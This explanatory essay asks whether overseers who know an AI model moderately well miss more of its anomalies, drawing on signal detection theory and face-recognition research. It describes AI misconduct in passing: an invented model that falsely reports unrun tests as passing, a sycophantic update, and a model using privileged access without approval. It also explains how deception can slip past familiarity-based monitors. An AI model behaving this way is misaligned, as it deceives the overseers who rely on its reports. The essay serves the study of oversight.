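# Does moderate familiarity with a model's style make overseers worse at spotting anomalies?

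## What does the question mean, and how are missed anomalies counted?

Organisations that build or use AI models rely on overseers, the people or other AI models that check a model's outputs for faults. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that many fields now regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. Tests before release are not enough. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed until after release.

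An overseer who works with one model for long enough learns its style, the regular features of its outputs, such as wording, layout, tone and habits of action. Their familiarity with the model is how much of this normal behaviour they have seen. An anomaly is an output that departs from what the model normally produces. The suspicion is that overseers who know a model moderately well miss more anomalies than either newcomers or people who know it thoroughly, even though one would expect familiarity to help.

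In an invented example, a company has a coding model repair its payroll program. The model reports that the repair is finished and that all 212 automatic tests pass, but it never ran the tests. It normally lists the commands it ran, and this time the list is missing. Three reviewers read the message. Ana has never used the model, so she doesn't know that a list is missing. She also has no reason to trust the message, so she runs the tests herself and finds that nine fail. Ben has used the model for two weeks and has read about sixty such messages, all of them true. This one reads much like the others, so he approves it. Chloe has studied the model for a year and has seen it omit the list before, nearly always when it had skipped the tests, so she checks the log.

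Ana could easily approve the message instead because it sounds competent, while Ben notices the missing list.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The middle-dip hypothesis is the claim that detection is worst at moderate familiarity and better at both ends. It comes down to two inequalities about misses, a miss being an anomaly that the overseer accepts as normal. Write m(none), m(some) and m(much) for the miss rates of overseers with no familiarity, moderate familiarity and thorough familiarity, all reading the same outputs and alike in every other respect that matters. The hypothesis requires m(some) > m(none) and also m(some) > m(much). Four other patterns compete with it:

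- Detection rises steadily with familiarity. Ben does better than Ana and Chloe does better than Ben, because each has a fuller picture of what is normal.
- Detection falls steadily. Every good output makes the overseer readier to accept the next one, and Chloe is the worst of the three.
- Detection peaks in the middle. Ben has seen enough to miss the list when it is gone and has not yet grown complacent.
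- Detection does not depend on familiarity, perhaps because nothing that people learn from reading a model's normal outputs bears on the fault in question.

A study that compares only novices with veterans cannot distinguish the middle dip from any of these, since it has no observations in the middle. Even with three groups, "moderate" has no natural unit, and the two weeks chosen for Ben were arbitrary. A researcher who picks the middle after seeing the data will often find a low point somewhere, so the hypothesis is testable only if someone fixes the levels beforehand.

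### Familiarity, skill and experience

Over a year, Chloe will become familiar with one model, meaning she will learn how it usually behaves. She will probably also learn more about payroll software and about AI in general. Knowing payroll software helps an engineer see that a tax calculation is wrong, whoever wrote it. General experience with AI might teach someone who has never used this model that coding models sometimes report tests they did not run. Any of these could make Chloe better at her job, but the hypothesis is only about familiarity with the model.

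The literature on oversight partly makes this distinction. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseers are usually either domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or oversight experts trained to detect AI failures. Gaube and colleagues add that overseers increasingly need to understand how a model behaves and what kinds of errors it makes. Such understanding is close to familiarity, although a person could learn some of it from documentation without reading many outputs.

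A study's result about one of these things can be mistaken for a result about another. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed about 27,000 chat transcripts and compared novices with people fluent in using AI. Novices more often had failures they did not notice, in which the conversation appeared to end well but did not give them what they needed. Fluent users had more failures overall, but these tended to be visible, and they also took on harder tasks. The study cannot show a dip at moderate familiarity because it compares only two groups and concerns skill with AI in general. It gives some reason to doubt that newcomers are as wary as Ana, because the novices in the transcripts were mostly passive.

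In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly sycophantic: it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, while the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI relied on the users' response and launched the update, then began to withdraw it three days later.

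This episode is consistent with the steady rise, because people who knew the model well noticed something and people who knew it less well did not. But the testers had other advantages, so the episode can't show that familiarity made the difference. They were experienced model designers who had absorbed OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, and their job was to look for faults, which nobody had asked the trial users to do. The testers' concern was with tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, so the episode suggests at most that thorough familiarity helps people notice a change in style. It provides no evidence about people with moderate familiarity.

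### Four kinds of fault

The payroll message had an odd feature, the missing list, and contained a false claim that the tests had passed. These are different faults, and there is no reason to assume that familiarity has the same effect on how well overseers spot each one.

Familiarity with a model ought to help most with spotting oddities of style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. One "goblin" in one answer is harmless, and a newcomer would have nothing to compare it with. The habit shows only across many outputs. OpenAI found it after users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the words a few times asked for them to be included in the resulting check. However, someone who gets to know a model during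 such a drift may learn the habit as part of its normal style.

Wrong content in a normal style is harder to spot. In the payroll case, this would be a model that ran the tests and honestly misread the result. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that incomplete or unnatural wording is often the easiest sign of error for machine translation users to detect. A fluent mistake lacks that sign, so skill in the subject should matter more than knowledge of the model. Such mistakes are also easy to undercount. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, reports factual accuracy on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged errors, which excludes conversations in which users accepted the errors as true.

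Unusual action concerns what a model does, such as deleting the nine failing tests instead of fixing the program. OpenAI found that, in simulated engineering work, Astra sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave automated processes broader permissions than the task required. An overseer who knows the model's habits may quickly see that an action is unusual but still have to decide whether it is bad. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly says that people who watch a system and step in only at exceptions need a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones.

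Deliberate deception is an output that leads the reader to a false belief and that the model has grounds to know is false. The false report of passing tests is an example, and OpenAI tests for such reports by counting how often its models claim to have taken actions, had tool access or run checks when they had not. A deceptive output need not be an anomaly. If a model reports unrun tests as passed every week, an overseer who compares this week's report with last week's will find nothing unusual. Familiarity helps against deception only if the model writes or acts differently when it deceives, or if the overseer has caught it before and learned the pattern. The dip at moderate familiarity could therefore be real for odd style and absent for deception, and an experiment that pooled the two might not detect it.

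### Counting misses

The usual way to score how well overseers detect anomalies comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to the oversight of AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, and Gaube and colleagues likewise treat monitoring as a signal detection task. Flagging an anomaly is a hit, and accepting one is a miss. Flagging a normal output is a false alarm, and accepting one is a correct rejection. The base rate is the share of outputs that are anomalous.

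Suppose three reviewers each read the same 100 outputs, of which 10 are anomalous. The numbers are invented.

| Reviewer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Accuracy | Miss rate | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 1 | 9 | 81 | 90% | 10% | 2.56 |
| Q | 2 | 8 | 2 | 88 | 90% | 80% | 1.17 |
| R | 7 | 3 | 2 | 88 | 95% | 30% | 2.53 |

P and Q have the same accuracy, but P misses one anomaly and Q misses eight. This is possible because most outputs are normal, so Q can make up for seven extra misses with seven fewer false alarms. A fourth reviewer who approved everything without reading it would also score 90%.

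Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well an observer can tell anomalies from normal outputs, whatever their readiness to flag. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* sets out, the simple model assumes that both kinds of output produce evidence of trouble that varies along a bell curve, and d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

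d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. P has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% (9 of the 90 normal outputs), which gives 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56. Q's rates are 20% and 2.2%, which give −0.84 − (−2.01) = 1.17, so Q is worse at telling anomalous outputs from normal ones.

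R is the interesting one. R's sensitivity is almost the same as P's, and R's accuracy is higher, but R misses three times as many anomalies. The difference lies in the criterion, which is how much evidence an observer demands before flagging something; the usual measure of it, minus half the sum of the same two z-scores, is 0 for P and 0.74 for R. Observers can move their criterion, and they do so when the rewards for hits or the costs of false alarms change. (With only ten anomalies, a gap between one miss and three could easily be luck, so a real comparison would need many more.)

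The middle-dip hypothesis can be true in two ways. Ben may miss more anomalies than Ana because he has become worse at telling them from normal output, or because he can tell them apart as well as she can but needs more evidence before he flags one. Similarly, Ana's low miss rate doesn't by itself show that she is good at detecting anomalies, since she would also miss few if she flagged nearly everything she read.

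The distinction also matters for AI overseers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models judge another assistant's recommendations on 19 tasks, for a total of 4,551 judgments, and varied how much detail the assistant gave about its own checking. The overseers caught between 99.3% and 100% of the planted errors at every level of detail. But as the accounts grew longer, the most susceptible overseer's false alarms rose from 58% to 96% of correct recommendations, while the rates for two frontier models barely changed. A single accuracy score would have made this look like a decline in the ability to find errors, even though the overseers found nearly all of them. The evidence exposing each error was always visible, so the result does not extend to faults that a model hides. The experiment also did not vary familiarity, which is an odd concept when the overseer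 may be the same model it is judging. Chen and colleagues do mention a known bias related to familiarity, which is that language models tend to rate their own outputs higher because those outputs are more familiar.

Ten anomalies in 100 is also a high base rate. For one sort of fault, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs in ordinary use would comply with the company's harassment policy. That leaves about 47 violations in 100,000 outputs, so a reviewer who approved everything would be right more than 99.95% of the time. A reviewer with P's hit and false-alarm rates would catch 42 of the violations and raise roughly 10,000 false alarms, almost 240 for every violation found. With R's rates, the reviewer would catch 33 and raise about 2,200 false alarms. Few organisations would put up with P for long, whatever harm the misses did.

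### Where the evidence has to come from

Nobody appears to have tested this directly. Searches of a preprint archive and the web in December 2026, aimed at work from 2025 and 2026, found no study that gave people three or more levels of familiarity with one model and counted the anomalies they missed. Among the closest work, *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* examines how people come to understand one system's errors, but it compares people by how well they know the source language, which is skill in the subject rather than familiarity with the system. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who talked with a chatbot over repeated sessions rated it as more competent and more useful as the sessions went on, but the ratings do not show whether they would also have overlooked more of its mistakes.

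Studies of face recognition, voice recognition and lie detection are a reasonable place to look instead, because the observer learns how one individual normally looks, sounds or behaves and must then notice when something does not fit. The researchers also know the right answer (whether the photograph shows that person, or whether the speaker is lying), so they can count hits and misses for observers with different amounts of exposure.

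## How could a little familiarity cause more misses than none?

Reading sixty of a model's messages gives an overseer a clearer idea of what is normal, but it also changes how often they expect trouble. If they come to expect less trouble faster than their idea of normal improves, they can miss more anomalies than someone who has read none, even though they have learned something true about the model.

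### A worked example

In the signal detection model, let x be the evidence of trouble that an output gives. Its bell curve is centred on 0 for normal outputs and on d′ for anomalies, with a spread of 1 for both. An anomaly gets through when its x falls below the criterion c:

miss rate = Φ(c − d′)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

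If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the overseer should flag an output as soon as it is more likely to be anomalous than normal. Let p be the share of anomalies that the overseer expects. Before reading, the odds against an anomaly are (1 − p)/p. Reading the output multiplies the odds in favour by the ratio of the two curves' heights at x, which is e^(d′x − d′²/2). The two balance where d′x − d′²/2 = ln((1 − p)/p), and solving for x gives the best criterion:

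c = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

In *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, Locke and Robinson (2021) give the same rule without the d′/2, because they measure the criterion from the midpoint between the curves.

The values of d′ and p for the three payroll reviewers are invented and show only that a dip is possible.

| Overseer | d′ | Expected rate p | Criterion c | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
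|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (newcomer) | 1.0 | 30% | 1.35 | 64% | 8.9% |
| Ben (moderate) | 1.3 | 5% | 2.91 | 95% | 0.2% |
| Chloe (thorough) | 3.0 | 5% | 2.48 | 30% | 0.7% |

Ben is better than Ana at telling anomalies from normal outputs, yet he misses 1.5 times as many. Lowering his estimate of the anomaly rate from 30% to 5% may also be reasonable. If he starts with Ana's guess of 30% and gives it as much weight as ten observed outputs, three of them bad, then seeing sixty good outputs lowers his estimate to 3 in 70, or about 4%.

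### When trust outruns discrimination

Write L for ln((1 − p)/p), which grows as the overseer comes to trust the model. It is 0.85 for Ana and 2.94 for Ben and Chloe. Putting the best criterion into the formula for misses gives

miss rate = Φ(L/d′ − d′/2)

Ben therefore misses more than Ana when his value of L/d′ − d′/2 is higher than hers. Rearranged, with subscripts for the two of them, the condition is

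L(Ben) > d′(Ben) × L(Ana)/d′(Ana) + d′(Ben) × (d′(Ben) − d′(Ana))/2

The right-hand side is 1.30, which corresponds to an expected anomaly rate of about 21%. Ben misses more anomalies than Ana if he expects fewer than about 21 in 100 outputs, and he expects only five. To match her miss rate with that expectation, he would need a d′ of 2.1, more than twice hers.

For a small step in familiarity, misses rise if the gain in L is more than c times the gain in d′. Chloe's trust has stopped growing, so every further gain in d′ cuts her misses. Detection therefore dips at moderate familiarity only if trust grows early and discrimination improves later. If the order were reversed, detection would peak at moderate familiarity.

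There is some reason to expect overseers to trust a model before they learn to recognize its failures. A clean record builds up from the first message, but learning what failures look like requires seeing some. At a 5% failure rate, sixty outputs contain only three failures on average, and Ben has seen none.

Experiments on rare targets support the account's claim about expectations. Misses rose from 7% to 30% when researchers cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity raised the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations but had no reliable effect on d′. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. Radiologists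 and baggage screeners did not differ reliably from novices, which suggests that if thoroughly familiar overseers escape the dip, they do so by discriminating better rather than by staying suspicious.

How common people expect a target to be affects how often they miss it, even when the true rate doesn't change. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, had 290 people on a crowdsourcing platform look for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images. These were mixed with images that had known answers, and the platform told people after each of those whether they had been right. When 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, people missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. When 50% did, they missed fewer and raised more false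 alarms.

None of these experiments varied how well people knew one particular source, and feedback complicates the comparison with Ben. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each trial whether they were right. In some categorization tasks without feedback, the shift reverses and people start to count more things as targets. Ben's trust should therefore grow fastest when he soon learns that the outputs he approved were sound, and might hardly grow at all if he never finds out.

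If trust causes the dip, Ben's false alarms should fall along with his hits, while his d′ holds steady or rises. Mixing known anomalies into his queue should reduce his misses.

### What the extra misses cost

Ben misses the most anomalies, but Ana makes the most mistakes overall. If 5% of outputs are anomalous, Ana gets 11.6% of all outputs wrong, Ben 4.9% and Chloe 2.1%. Ana raises many false alarms because she expects six times as many anomalies as there are. Ben does barely better than he would by approving everything unread, which would get 5% wrong.

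Whether Ben is worse than Ana depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, calculate the value of a criterion by adding the values of its four outcomes, each weighted by how often it occurs. If correct decisions do no harm, Ben does more damage than Ana only when a miss is more than about 5.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes a similar break-even figure for AI tools that save time but let errors through. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and adds three faults per hundred tasks is worth using only if a fault takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

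If a miss does twenty times as much harm as a false alarm, which is plausible for a payroll program, the best criterion is lower because ln 20 is subtracted from L. Ben's L falls from 2.94 to −0.05 and his criterion from 2.91 to 0.61. He then misses 25% of anomalies and flags 27% of normal outputs. He gets more than a quarter of all outputs wrong instead of a twentieth, but the total harm per hundred outputs falls from 95 to 50, where one unit is the harm of one false alarm.

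Ana should take the same costs into account. With her best criterion, she then misses fewer than 1% of anomalies, but only because she flags 95% of normal outputs, and her total cost is 91. Chloe misses 6.5% at a cost of 13. So the dip in misses is still there, and Ben is still a better overseer than Ana. Ben's advantage over Ana would hold for any costs, because an overseer who knows the true rate, discriminates better and sets the best criterion can't do worse overall than one who discriminates less well, even if the better discriminator misses more anomalies.

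So the dip is a real failing only if Ben expects fewer anomalies than there are or gives too little weight to a miss. Either could easily happen. Suppose he learns of an anomaly only when he flags it himself. If 50 of every 1,000 outputs are anomalous and he misses 95% of them, he will find fewer than three on average. If he takes that as the true rate, he will demand still more evidence before flagging an output and find even fewer.

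Giving misses more weight may not shift a reviewer's criterion enough, since Locke and Robinson note that people commonly move it less far than they should. In one task they re-analysed, correctly identifying a high tone earned four times as much as correctly identifying a low one. The best criterion was −0.4 from the midpoint, but healthy participants averaged −0.13, about a third of the way. If Ben moved only a third of the way towards his new criterion, he would still miss about 80% of anomalies. Moving too little would also make the original dip shallower. If all three reviewers moved only half as far from the midpoint as they should, with misses and false alarms weighted equally, they would miss 47%, 69% and 16% of anomalies.

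### Knowing that the model varies, but not how

Besides trust, a dip could come from knowing that a model's style varies without knowing which parts stay the same. Ben has seen the payroll model's messages vary in length and tone, so he may take the missing list of commands as one more variation. Chloe knows that the model includes the list every day, even though its tone changes.

Suppose a measurable feature of normal outputs has a standard deviation of 1, and anomalies score 3 higher on average with the same standard deviation. Both reviewers try to flag anything more than two standard deviations above the normal mean. Chloe knows the standard deviation is 1, so she flags scores more than 2 above the mean and misses 16% of anomalies. Ben thinks it is 2, so he flags only scores more than 4 above the mean and misses 84%.

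Something like this happens with faces. Ritchie, Kramer and colleagues, in *Multiple-image arrays in face matching tasks with and without memory*, asked 31 people whether a photograph showed the same person as a set of four others. People correctly rejected strangers 76% of the time when the four photographs differed widely in lighting, age and hairstyle, and 87% of the time when they came from a single video. With the varied photographs, people also accepted more genuine matches, and their sensitivity (d′) did not reliably change. The case is only partly parallel, because the experiment shows an effect of variety, not that people did worse after seeing more. Four varied photographs were not reliably worse than a single photograph for rejecting strangers.

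Research on how people learn categories gives weaker support. In a well-known finding, people judged that a round object midway in size between a coin and a pizza was a pizza, apparently because pizzas vary more in size. Yang and Wu (2014), in *Category variability effect in category learning with auditory stimuli*, tested for the same tendency with tones. As 41 students gained practice, the share who assigned an in-between tone to the less variable category fell from 68% to 41%. This was the expected direction, but the final figure was not reliably different from an even split. The students also used different strategies, and some consistently favored the less variable category.

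If Ben misses anomalies because he overestimates how much the model varies, the variety of the messages he has read should matter more than how many he has read without finding a problem. He should do worse after sixty very different messages than after sixty similar ones. He should mostly miss anomalies in features that never change in the model's normal writing, and a short list of those features should help him more than a warning that anomalies are common.

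### Growing confident and checking less

Ana may do well simply because she runs the tests. If Ben has stopped running them, he could miss more than she does without judging any message differently. Caruso and colleagues describe a similar distinction in visual search. A "quitting threshold" sets how long a person looks before deciding nothing is there, and it is separate from how much evidence they need to call something a target.

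Lijo treats checking as a search. If a fault is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find. An overseer who weighs their own time against the loss from a fault will check for κ × ln(q/q†) minutes, where q is the error rate they believe in and q† is the rate below which checking isn't worth the time. The threshold q† equals κ divided by the difference between the loss from a fault that escapes and the loss from repairing one that is caught. With this checking time, the miss rate is q†/q. An overseer who believes the error rate is a tenth as high therefore misses ten times as many faults, unless the rate they believe in is at or below q†, in which case they don't check and miss them all.

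In Lijo's example, a fault takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, or 600 if it escapes, so q† is 0.85%. With the beliefs from the table, Ana checks for 18 minutes and misses 2.8% of faults, while Ben checks for nine minutes and misses 17%. If Ben came to believe the error rate was 0.5%, he would check nothing. Chloe shares Ben's original belief in a 5% error rate, but she knows to open the log. If that cuts her search time to one minute, she checks for less than three and a half minutes and misses 3.4%. Ben misses the most because he has lost Ana's caution but hasn't gained Chloe's knowledge of where to look.

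Lijo tested how a mistaken belief about the error rate affected an AI reviewer that checked the figures in AI-written briefs against company filings. The reviewer passed no wrong figures when its instructions gave the true error rate. When they gave a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs. However, the reviewer tended to check everything or almost nothing, so the smooth trade-off in the formula describes it poorly and may describe people no better.

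The way people's confidence grows with experience fits a dip in detection rather well. In *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), people learning tasks such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms did not start out overconfident. After a few cases their confidence rose much faster than their performance, then levelled off for a while as performance slowly improved. Even watching a three-minute video of a pilot landing a plane made people more confident that they could do it themselves, according to *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*. Neither paper measured checking, but *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that operators become complacent more readily with highly reliable machines.

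If reduced checking causes the dip, Ben should spend less time on each message and open fewer logs than Ana. His extra misses should be faults that only a check would reveal, and the dip should disappear if all three reviewers have to run the same checks.

### Attending to the familiar surface

An overseer who has just learned a model's layout and tone may spend their attention there. Suppose that an output offers two independent pieces of evidence, one from its style and one from its content, and that the overseer adds them with weights s and t. For an anomaly that affects only the content, with strength a, sensitivity is

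d′ = t × a/√(s² + t²)

Ana has no style to compare, so she attends only to the content, and her d′ is a. If Ben weights content and style equally, his d′ falls to 0.71a, because the style adds only noise. When a is 1 and both expect 30% anomalies, Ana misses 64% of them and Ben misses 80%. This difference doesn't depend on any change in trust. Chloe would avoid the loss if she had learned from long experience that a tidy layout is weak evidence that the sums are right.

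Chen and colleagues found that AI overseers kept catching planted errors however elaborate the account was, which counts against the idea that a polished account hides faults. But those errors were easy to see, whereas Ben has to search for errors.

If this is a surface effect, Ben should be better than Ana at spotting odd style but worse at spotting wrong content. His d′ for wrong content, not just his criterion, should be worse than hers. Removing the outputs' usual formatting should help him and make little difference to her.

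### Faults that leave no trace in style

Familiarity with a model's style, at any level, doesn't help an overseer detect an anomaly that leaves the style unchanged. If nothing else in the output reveals the anomaly, the overseer's sensitivity (d′) is zero, and the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate at every criterion. An overseer who flags 10% of normal outputs will then catch 10% of these anomalies.

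In that case, moving the criterion doesn't solve the problem. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a similar case, in which AI judges looked for omissions in AI-written clinical notes. The researchers changed what the judge checked, how it answered, how many votes it got and how the prompt was worded, and also let an optimiser rewrite the prompt. Each change only traded hits against false alarms along the same weak curve, and none made the judge usable for picking out faulty notes.

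*From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues more generally that nothing in a legal document points to what its author left out, so the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. That is too strong for the payroll message, where Chloe notices the omitted list because the model nearly always includes one. But it holds when a draft fails to cite a court decision that no earlier draft had reason to mention. Familiarity doesn't help an overseer tell drafts with this kind of fault from drafts without it, but it can still make the overseer more trusting or less inclined to check. Misses should therefore rise from Ana to Ben and stay high for Chloe, unless she looks at something other than the text.

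## What does research on familiar and unfamiliar faces show?

A border officer checking a passport has to decide whether the photograph shows the traveller, much as an overseer has to decide whether a new output fits what a model normally produces. People are very good at matching faces they know but surprisingly bad at matching unfamiliar ones.

In a typical test, people look at a photograph of a stranger and decide whether the same person appears among ten other photographs. *Are We Face Experts?* (Young and Burton) reports that they get about 30% of these decisions wrong, even with unlimited time and photographs taken on the same day in similar poses. Photographs of one person vary with lighting, camera, expression and hair, and viewers who don't know the person cannot tell whether a difference comes from the photograph or from the person. *Why has research in face recognition progressed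 so slowly?* (Burton, 2013) illustrates this with pictures of one woman taken minutes apart. Two pictures from the same camera are easy to match, but a second camera and a change of hairstyle make the match much harder. A friend would have little trouble, having seen her in many lights and with her hair both up and down.

Young and Burton report that even passport officers with 20 years' experience can perform poorly with strangers' faces. They also describe a study in which supermarket cashiers knew that some customers would present fake identity cards and that the best cashier would earn a bonus. The cashiers still accepted many cards that showed someone else who looked somewhat like the customer.

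Seeing more of a particular person does help people recognize that person. *Understanding face identification through within-person variability in appearance* (Bindemann and Hole, 2020) reviews an experiment in which people searched for a target among 30 faces. They were right 50% of the time with one photograph of the target and about 90% with six, but the improvement did not extend to other faces, so it came from familiarity with one face rather than skill with faces in general. If models are like faces in this respect, Chloe would have learned little about how the next model behaves from her year with the payroll model.

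### Forty photographs of two women

The best-known demonstration is a sorting task from *Variability in photos of the same face* (2011). Jenkins, White and colleagues printed 20 internet photographs of each of two Dutch celebrities on cards and shuffled them. They asked 20 British students who did not know either woman to group the photographs by person, taking as long and making as many piles as they liked.

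The correct answer was two piles, and no student found it. The students' median was 7.5 piles, their most common answer was nine, and their answers ranged from three to 16. Then 20 Dutch volunteers who knew the celebrities sorted the same cards. Their median was two, and almost all of them made no mistakes.

Nearly all the British students' errors came from sorting photographs of one woman as if they showed several people. The students seldom put photographs of both women in the same pile. They made less than one such error each on average, as did the Dutch volunteers.

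In a later version of the task that Bindemann and Hole describe, the researchers told people beforehand that the pack contained only two people. Those who didn't know the faces then sorted the cards almost perfectly. They could evidently see which photographs were more alike, but without being told the number, they hadn't known how different two photographs of the same woman could be.

### Telling together and telling apart

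Jenkins and colleagues distinguish two abilities that "recognition" usually covers. "Telling together" means seeing that different photographs show the same person, and "telling apart" means seeing that photographs show different people.

A model's normal outputs can be compared to genuine photographs of one person, and an anomaly to a photograph of an impostor. Flagging a normal but unusual-looking output is then a failure to tell together (a false alarm), and accepting an anomaly is a failure to tell apart (a miss). The middle-dip hypothesis is about misses, but the large improvement in the sorting task was in telling together. Both groups so rarely merged photographs of different people, the error that corresponds to a miss, that familiarity had little room to reduce it. The experiment also had no moderately familiar group.

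People who are reluctant to put any two photographs together will rarely merge two people, so the few merging errors don't show that viewers who don't know the faces are good at spotting impostors. Bindemann and Hole report that such viewers frequently mistake two people for one when they have to give a yes or no answer about a pair of photographs.

The two abilities also seem to be largely separate. People who do well on pairs showing the same person do not generally do well on pairs showing different people, according to *Understanding face matching* (2022), and some studies find a weak negative correlation. Over a long testing session, accuracy on different-person pairs can fall while accuracy on same-person pairs stays about the same. One ability could therefore develop before the other, and if people learn to tolerate a person's variation before they learn to reject impostors, someone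 with moderate familiarity could accept more impostors than a stranger would.

Tolerance does grow with familiarity. In another experiment, Jenkins and colleagues had 20 students rate 480 photographs of 40 British celebrities from 1 (an extremely poor likeness) to 7 (an extremely good one). Students rated only the celebrities they knew. The more students who knew a celebrity, the higher the average rating of that celebrity's photographs, with a correlation of 0.95. Jenkins and colleagues treat how widely known a face was as a sign of how well the raters knew it. British passport rules required someone who had known the applicant for at least two years to certify that the photograph was a true likeness, but Jenkins and colleagues point out that almost any photograph of the applicant will look like a good likeness to such a person.

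This resembles the worry about Ben, who has come to accept a wide range of messages as normal. However, all 480 photographs were genuine, so the students were right to accept them. The experiment does not show whether they would have accepted photographs of a lookalike as readily.

Burton (2026) notes in *Representations for face recognition* that people can match familiar faces even in highly distorted images. This does not mean that they overlook the distortion. Likewise, an overseer may be sure that a message came from the usual model and still notice something odd about it.

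### Familiarity as a record of variation

In a 2026 paper, Burton proposes that people getting to know a face learn the range of appearances that count as that person. That range depends on what each viewer happens to have seen, so two people who know the same actor, one from films and one from family life, represent the actor's face differently. Burton rejects the view, assumed by many older theories, that the mind stores a fixed description of each person, such as the exact spacing of the eyes, nose and mouth, and calls it "essentialist". Burton also rejects their own earlier proposal that the mind stores an average of the images it has seen.

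Burton and colleagues ran a separate principal component analysis on many photographs of each of several Hollywood actors. This statistical method finds the main ways in which a set of images varies. The first three components were the same for every actor and captured the head turning, nodding, and moving nearer to or further from the camera. Later components captured changes in the face itself, and these differed from actor to actor. The components from Tom Cruise's photographs reconstructed a new photograph of him much better than the components from Hugh Jackman's did. Knowing how one face varies is therefore of limited use with another, which fits the finding that practice with one target did not help people find others.

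A fixed description of a face also doesn't easily explain how people recognise someone at different ages. People can recognise Paul McCartney in photographs taken decades apart, but it is hard to say what single set of measurements those faces share. Burton and colleagues trained models on photographs of 1960s pop stars from one period of their lives and tested them on photographs from another. The models recognised the stars considerably better when the training had grouped each star's photographs together, even if all of those photographs came from the star's twenties.

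Kramer, Young and Burton built a fuller model in 2018, using several thousand photographs. The number of photographs of each person ranged from one to many, so familiarity varied by degrees. The model also used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the features that bring photographs of one person close together while keeping different people far apart. According to Burton, the model was better at recognising new photographs of a person, matching unseen pairs and coping with degraded images when it had more photographs of that person. It also relied less on hair and the outline of the face and more on the eyes, nose and mouth, which change less from one photograph to another. Chloe similarly relies on the list of commands rather than on the length or tone of the message.

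Burton reports no dip in the model's performance. But unlike Ben, the model had the advantage of labels identifying the person in each training photograph, so it learned how a person's face differs from other people's as well as how that face varies.

### How tolerance could outrun rejection

In *Seeing through disguise*, Noyes, Parde and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of familiarity without that contrast on a neural network. The network had learned to identify faces in general but not the particular people in the test, so the researchers made it familiar with them by averaging its internal descriptions of several photographs of each person. It then got better at recognising people who had disguised themselves to look different, but worse at telling similar-looking people apart. When the researchers instead trained it on the differences between people as well as on how each person's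 appearance varies, it improved at both tasks.

An invented calculation shows one way in which averaging could do this. Suppose each photograph is a list of numbers with two parts, one that reflects the person and one that reflects the lighting, pose and expression. Each part has length 1, and the second part is unrelated from one photograph to the next. Averaging n photographs of a person preserves the first part and shrinks the second to a length of 1/√n. If similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, the typical similarity between the average and a new photograph of the same person is

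1/√(2(1 + 1/n))

Suppose also that a lookalike's first part has a similarity of 0.8 to the real person's. The lookalike's photograph then scores 80% as high as a genuine one.

| Photographs averaged | Similarity of a genuine photograph | Similarity of a lookalike's photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

An observer who accepts any score above 0.45 will typically accept the genuine photograph and reject the lookalike when comparing them with one photograph. With four photographs, the observer will typically accept both. But the gap between the two scores is also wider with four, so the observer has better information and could use it by raising the cut-off to a point between them. However, genuine photographs show only how high the real person scores, not how close a lookalike's score can come to that.

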